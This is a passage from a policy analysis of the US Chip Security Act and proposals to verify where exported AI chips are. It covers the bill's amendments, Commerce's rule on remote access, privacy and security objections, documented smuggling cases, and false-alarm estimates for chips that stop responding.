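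The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location verification. The clauses on these measures limit what Commerce must do under this law, but they do not ban kill switches or change Commerce's powers under other laws.

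### How the text changed

The first version of the bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 May 2025. Two months later, U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) proposed changes to that text, several of which were kept.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
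| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for holders of a licence or other authorisation | Compulsory for the same holders | Commerce may require them |
| Study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Required | Removed | Not included |

The new standard is easier to meet because a landmark in Singapore can show that a chip is not in China without establishing whether it is in Johor or Singapore. But someone could move a chip from its approved site in Malaysia to an unapproved one in Thailand, and it would still meet the standard.

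The earlier drafts required reports only from people with a licence or other authorisation who obtained credible information about diversion or tampering. Many sales to Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence at the time. Under the June amendment, Commerce could demand a report whenever a check could not rule out that a chip had been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. That would produce earlier warnings, but Commerce could also decide not to require any reports.

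The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that their chips would not reach the Chinese military.

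*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version as requiring verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the requirement applied only as far as it was consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations to Congress. The department could therefore weaken a law it disliked by recommending very little.

### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was not law on 5 December 2026. Congressional leaders were negotiating its inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

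On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for adding the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they might publish the package within days. Its wording could still differ from the June amendment, and both chambers would have to pass it before it went to the president.

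The package includes two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Critics often attack the three bills together, so those who oppose the package may not oppose tracking. For example, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave chip measures out of the defence bill, arguing that they would harm the American AI chip industry.

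### The November rule on rented computing power

A location check cannot detect that a company in Shenzhen is remotely using a chip in Johor. The June amendment would require Commerce to study ways to detect chips illegally "diverted or accessed", but the mechanism it then requires would only have to detect diversion. Commerce's rule of 19 November 2026 addresses remote access through licensing instead.

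The rule's licence requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It begins when a site provides them with "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. For each chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value processed

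An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Commerce adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't get under the threshold by dividing one large cluster on paper. But a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. That would be inconvenient for training one large model but practical for running many copies of a finished one.

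The rule also applies if the operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, programs that choose which products or posts to show people, because it does not consider them as serious a security threat.

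To apply the rule, operators have to find out who owns their customers and, for the exemption, what the chips are being used for. A Chinese developer could rent through a front company, much as a smuggler buys through one. An operator has more chance than a distributor to notice this, because a rental produces continuing payments and network traffic, while a distributor may never hear from a buyer again. Checking whether the exemption applies is harder, since the same chips can switch within a day from running a shopping site's recommendations to training a chatbot. The original Chip Security Act would have had Commerce study ways to verify what a chip is being used for, but the July 2025 draft dropped this.

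BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. A future administration could repeal it, as the present one did with the AI Diffusion Rule. NVIDIA supports legislation to give the remote-access rules a statutory basis, and the negotiators have included remote access in the AI Overwatch Act.

### Security holes and foreign trust

Opponents of tracking argue that making a chip respond to an outside server gives hackers another target. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips should contain no kill switches or back doors (hidden means of access). He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It had built-in access for the authorities, and a researcher soon found a flaw in it.

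The argument is much stronger against a kill switch than against a timed reply. An attacker who took over a kill switch could shut down a data centre, whereas one who took over a landmark server could mainly falsify a chip's recorded position. Still, the software that answers pings could contain flaws. The July 2025 draft stated that it did not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June amendment narrows that assurance to mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" it. It also postpones the explicit analysis of new vulnerabilities to the second assessment, a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory. Moving that analysis into the first report would answer much of the objection.

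On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing American legislators' calls for tracking. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. Even a proposed tracking law can therefore give a government grounds to question American chips. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it would have reason to cast doubt on Nvidia's anyway. In July 2026, Beijing denounced all three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

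The sales at risk in China are now limited. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there last quarter. How buyers in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia react matters more. To avoid tracking, they would have to find a non-American supplier with enough comparable chips, because the law would cover every American designer, including AMD.

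Under the June amendment, Commerce would assess foreign competitors every year. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if other export-control powers had not dealt with the competition. It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative justification for it. The bill's supporters argue that tracking could increase exports by making it safer to relax other controls. Commerce's first report would have to include any recommendations for doing so. Looser controls might appeal to countries like Malaysia that now face licence requirements, but the amendment does not promise these countries anything.

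### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association has warned that mandatory tracking might be infeasible. This is a reasonable concern about a system that has to withstand determined smugglers, but it is less convincing as an objection to this bill, which permits audits and certifications and requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review published an account by Bill Foster on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia had privately called tracking feasible. Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-sponsored the bill, so he has an interest in that account. But it became more credible 18 days later, when Nvidia announced its own requirement for overseas neoclouds.

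### Cost and privacy

The network would cost only about $12.50 a chip each year, on the earlier estimate for a million chips. Four audit visits a year at $4,500 each would cost $18 a chip for a company with 1,000 chips but $180 a chip for one with 100, so small cloud companies would have more reason to prefer pings. The June amendment requires a cost analysis before Commerce proposes regulations but sets no limit on the cost.

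The proposed register raises a greater privacy concern than the pings, which do not show what a chip is being used for. With the register, the US government would know who uses each American AI chip abroad, and a leak would reveal to competitors and hostile governments where the world's data centres are. The amendment directs Commerce to make allowance for countries whose laws protect personal data or require companies to store data locally, but it does not limit how long Commerce may keep the records or who else may see them. Congress could reduce the risk by setting those limits and having Commerce record a company's name without details of its customers.

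### Slow deadlines and predictable audits

Some critics think the bill asks for too little. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. She also considers the deadlines far too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them.

Her objection to the audits is sound. The bill would not prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits, so the department could largely solve the problem through its regulations. But a later administration would find it harder to drop a requirement written into the law.

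Commerce could act before the bill's deadlines. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China in 2025 was 480,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, about 240,000 more would arrive during the extra six months that a July 2025 change to the bill allows. Tracking would prevent only some of that, and Commerce needs time to test the methods. But it could use that time better by starting with newer chips and buyers in high-risk countries instead of waiting for one system that works everywhere.

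### Commercial interests and the shift in Nvidia's position

Nvidia is paid for a chip whether the buyer keeps it or smuggles it, so better enforcement could reduce its sales. Epoch AI's count of 466,000 smuggled chips would be worth about $14 billion at $31,000 each, though part of that would go to server makers and many older chips cost less. Nvidia would lose much less if honest customers bought the chips instead, as they probably would while demand exceeds supply. The company also risks penalties and tighter controls if the smuggling continues.

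Nvidia's position has changed considerably. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip measure, from the defence bill. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, accused the company of claiming to support his bill after spending $5 million to fight it. In its November announcement, Nvidia offered to work with Congress against smuggling but did not endorse the Chip Security Act.

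Supporters have interests too. Huizenga presents the bill as a way to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, urged the committee to approve it in its *Action Alert* (2026). Senator Warren backs all three bills and wants the United States to tag every exported chip so officials can tell which country it goes to. Companies that build verification software would gain customers from a mandate. Large American cloud companies could use the certification option, while many of their foreign competitors would have to accept pings or audits.

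CSET, the Georgetown research centre, sells neither chips nor tracking software, and it recommends combining pings with inspections. The June amendment would permit that combination, but Commerce could instead choose certifications and periodic audits without pings.

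## Whether location verification would close the known routes

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept audits or company statements instead of pings, so its effect would depend on what the department chose. This section tests a stricter system that no government has yet adopted. Every newly exported data-centre chip would have to respond to a landmark server within 60 days of delivery and at least once a week after that, and a registry would record where each chip should be.

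### Front companies that forward whole servers

A company that sends its servers straight on to China never installs them at the declared address, so the first warning would be the missed 60-day deadline. The replicas that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly set up for inspectors would not have prevented that warning, because a non-working replica cannot sign a reply.

The servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 would all have been overdue for a location check by about mid-July. That is a month before Super Micro's audit of the warehouse and five months before the Commerce Department's inspection, but too late to stop those shipments.

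Alerts about earlier orders would have been more useful. The buyer, Company-1, bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, or about $104 million a month if it spread its orders evenly. If Super Micro had stopped supplying it after four months (60 days for the deadline and another 60 to investigate), Company-1 would have received about $420 million worth. But a buyer who knew about the deadline might order faster, and could claim its data centre was not ready.

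Investigators would still have had to visit the warehouse, find the logistics firm and establish who knew about the plan, because a missed deadline provides none of that evidence. Someone inside the supplier could also try to explain the alerts away, as prosecutors say happened with the compliance team's questions, so the alerts should go to BIS as well.

### Cloud companies with missing chips

For a cloud company such as Megaspeed, pings would give a running count of working chips, and a registry would list the serial numbers of those that did not respond. Journalists could only work out from trade records that about 50,000 chips were unaccounted for.

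The registry might have given Nvidia little extra warning about Megaspeed, although its pings would have supplied better evidence. Megaspeed reportedly made most of its purchases in the six weeks before mid-May 2025. Those chips would have become overdue between around the start of June and mid-July, after the buying rush had ended. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

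CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Weekly location pings from the chips would have made much of that work unnecessary. But chips in storage don't send pings, so somebody would still have had to search the warehouses for them.

A registry would also help when a server turns up in China. Two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The server maker Gigabyte says a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai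 was shipped* (2026). Investigators with such a server's serial number could look up its registered owner and the date of its last reply.

### Small lots sold through brokers

The shipments in the C4ADS report, Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), were worth on average about as much as one eight-chip server. Regulators would learn within 60 days that such a server had not responded, but a single unresponsive server could easily be broken or waiting for installation. They also might not know who had it. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors supplying many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. Investigators would have to follow invoices from one reseller to the next, often in several countries, to find a single machine.

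### Chips that stay in the hub

A chip in Johor would pass every location check even if a developer in Shenzhen were using it remotely. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* both raise this objection, and location pings alone cannot detect such use.

A registry would help if the owner were openly Chinese and had bought the chips without the necessary licence. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a think tank that favours tighter controls, reports that Commerce's May 2026 guidance let companies keep operating such chips. A registry that listed each owner's parent company could have identified these sales as they happened, but it would have missed a subsidiary that used a front company.

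Rented computing requires a different check, and Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the capacity that cloud companies provide to their customers. If a company operated 10,000 chips but its customer records accounted for only 6,000, an auditor could ask who was using the rest. They rate the method as moderately effective, and nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. Regulators would also have to establish who owned each customer, as Commerce's November rule on remote access already requires.

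### What silence proves

A chip in Shenzhen would respond too slowly to pass the location check, so a smuggler has good reason to stop it from responding at all. Burga argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a missing response is still a useful warning, because although it does not prove that the chip was smuggled, there is no longer proof that it wasn't. CSIS counters that a missing response is not reliable evidence of diversion, because the largest cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once and some data centres have little or no internet connection.

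How much an alert is worth depends on how many honest chips are also silent. Consider an invented example with 1 million chips, of which 2 per cent (20,000) have been diverted. Of these, 95 per cent fall silent, and so do 3 per cent of the 980,000 honest chips:

true alerts = 20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000

false alerts = 980,000 × 0.03 = 29,400

share of alerts that are true = 19,000 ÷ 48,400 ≈ 39 per cent

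The remaining 1,000 diverted chips pass the checks. Only 2 per cent of all chips are diverted, and a chip that triggers an alert is about 20 times as likely to have been diverted as one picked at random. Even so, most alerts would concern honest owners.

The result changes greatly with the assumptions. Each row of the table still assumes that 95 per cent of diverted chips fall silent.

| Chips diverted | Honest chips silent | Total alerts | Alerts that are true |
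|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 28,800 | 66% |
| 2% | 3% | 48,400 | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 117,000 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 34,600 | 14% |
| 10% | 3% | 122,000 | 78% |

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China equals about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so 2 per cent is a plausible figure for a worldwide system. The share is probably higher among new cloud companies in Southeast Asia, which would make alerts there more reliable than alerts in, say, Ireland.

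### Grouping the alerts

BIS could learn much more by grouping the alerts by site. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and smugglers took half the chips from each of 40. An affected site would have about 490 silent chips, made up of 475 of the 500 diverted ones and 15 of the honest ones. An honest site would have about 30. If honest chips fell silent independently, an honest site would almost never have more than 60, so a threshold of 100 silent chips would identify the 40 affected sites with hardly any false alarms.

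In reality, a power cut or a new firewall can stop every chip in a data centre from responding. In the worst case for this method, all the non-responses unrelated to diversion would come from about 29 sites where every chip had stopped responding. BIS would then have 69 sites to investigate, and diversion would have affected 58 per cent of them. Visiting them all would cost about $310,000, at the earlier estimate of $4,500 a visit.

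BIS might detect diversion in small lots by grouping servers by seller, since grouping them by site does not help. If a reseller supplied one server each to 60 small companies, about two of the servers would normally be silent at a 3 per cent rate. If 40 were silent, BIS would have reason to investigate the reseller, even though no individual buyer looked unusual. BIS could also group buyers by address, as it did with the Hong Kong offices it put on the Entity List.

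Waiting a month before acting on an alert would remove many of the false alarms. If nine-tenths of the silent chips that had not been smuggled responded again in that time, only 2,940 of them would still be silent, and about 87 per cent of the alerts would be correct. But the smuggler would gain another month. BIS could wait before visiting an established customer, but ask suppliers to pause new deliveries to a recently founded one.

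With any of these methods, a chip's failure to respond does not prove a crime. A company may have moved its chips without telling anyone, or lost its data-centre space in a dispute. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the operator DayOne ended its relationship with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, after the United States blacklisted it. A company that loses its space this way may have to switch off its chips when investigators most want to locate them.

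### Isolated data centres and chips already sold

Some data centres deliberately have no outside connection, for example to protect sensitive data. Their owners could register them as offline before the chips are delivered and agree to surprise inspections. If chips elsewhere unexpectedly failed to report, that would still be a useful warning. A smuggler could claim this exemption too, so inspectors would have to test working chips instead of counting boxes.

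Avellar and Grunewald suggest two cheaper ways to supplement visits. An auditor could direct an employee through the building on live video, giving unpredictable instructions to make a staged recording harder. BIS could also have owners mail in chips for inspection, and keep a stock of replacements so that their work is not interrupted for long. They propose starting both measures in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

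Chips already abroad are a larger gap. The committee version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. A server already running in Malaysia would therefore come under the law only when it next changed hands or crossed a border, and a smuggler would not report either event. Chips already smuggled into China would stay outside the system. If Nvidia made the necessary software a condition of repairs, honest owners might agree to install it, which would bring more of the older chips into the registry. The gap would also shrink as old chips wore out or became obsolete.

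### Resale and the registry

Honest companies sell used chips too. If the registry still showed the first owner, the system would flag a chip that its new owner was lawfully using elsewhere. CNAS (2025) recommends that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. To encourage owners to comply, BIS could hold the registered owner responsible for a chip until the buyer confirmed the transfer.

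CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times it is resold. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Designers know the serial numbers and many of the first buyers, but they would be reporting on their own customers. BIS has the legal authority and the licence files, but it has sometimes taken more than a year to add a suspicious company to its watch list. A third party would avoid the designers' conflict of interest if BIS certified and supervised it, but it would still depend on BIS to punish owners who gave it false information.

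The registry would also need to record licences. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. An H200 that replies from Shanghai may therefore be there lawfully, while a B200 that replies from the same building would need investigating.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that covering re-exports would require cooperation from resellers and foreign governments. Showing each hub government the entries for its own territory, including the names of importers, which Malaysia has requested, might help secure that cooperation.

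### How much the system would help

CSET concludes that location verification would improve enforcement by generating leads and imposing costs on smugglers. But it finds "significant shortcomings" that limit the system's effectiveness and overall value, and says they have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the report, told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that it is impossible to know how much. He said enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling is impossible.

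Under CSET's proposal, companies would initially choose how to verify locations. BIS could compare the results after a test period and then decide whether to require a particular method. This would reduce the risk of requiring a system that doesn't work, but smugglers could exploit the weakest methods in the meantime.

Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper IAPS first published, are more optimistic. They rate ping-based checks as highly effective and argue that a method can be useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. They would use pings for continuous monitoring, follow up on anomalies with video checks, and save visits for the most serious cases. AI Frontiers also presents tracking as an early warning that would help a small agency choose its targets. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, is among the supporters who expect tracking to make larger exports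 safe.

CSET and IAPS agree on much of the design, and both expect investigators to follow up the alerts. The main uncertainty is whether BIS would have the capacity. At its 2025 pace, BIS would need 26 years to check each of the 48,400 alerts in the example separately, whereas visiting 69 sites would add less than 4 per cent to a year's work. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close its resource gap.

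The optimistic case is therefore convincing for large buyers but much less so for single servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, does not expect the company's tracking software to be enough. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together.

### Lessons from older dual-use goods

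AI servers are much easier to track than most of the electronics that reach Russia or Iran.

| | AI servers | Most other controlled electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Roughly $31,000 a chip | Often a few dollars a part |
| Makers | A handful of chip designers | Many manufacturers |
| Connection | Usually networked in a data centre | Usually none once inside a weapon |
| Identity | A secret key inside the chip | A printed part number and batch code |

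Tracking a $10 microcontroller would cost $12.50 a year, more than the price of the part, and the part has no way to send a report from inside a missile. Investigators will still need tips, payment records and recovered parts to trace such goods.

Large machine tools are more like AI servers, since they are expensive and stay in one place. Some manufacturers fit them with sensors that lock the machine after a move until the manufacturer approves the new site. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* notes that past monitoring of exported products usually focused on where they were, while newer approaches also try to restrict who can use them. A lock would work better than a ping against a smuggler who ignored questions, but it would also raise the fears Nvidia has voiced about kill switches.

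Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. A chip registry has the same weakness as facility inspections, because it covers only the chips and sites that someone has entered. To find unregistered chips, BIS would have to compare the registry with factory output, customs records and offers for sale in China.

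### How smugglers might adapt

If a trader redirected servers from Malaysia to Turkey or India, the registry would still show that their chips were not responding to location checks. This is an advantage over rules that apply to a few named countries, since earlier routes to Russia moved within months. But investigators would still need the new hub's permission to inspect a site, so smugglers would probably look for places that refuse or delay inspections.

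Buyers evading export controls could also turn to older chips that location verification does not cover, or to chips that American companies did not design. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Tracking software from Nvidia or AMD would not cover such orders, and preventing them would depend on the manufacturer checking who its customers were.

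Renting chips abroad is probably the easiest alternative to smuggling them, because Chinese developers already do it on a large scale. Suppose tracking prevented smugglers from moving 240,000 H100-equivalents into China in a year, half of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. If Chinese developers replaced half of those chips by renting, their available computing power would fall by only 120,000 H100-equivalents. The United States would still gain some control, because it could press a cloud company in Malaysia to end a contract, whereas it cannot recover a server from Shenzhen.
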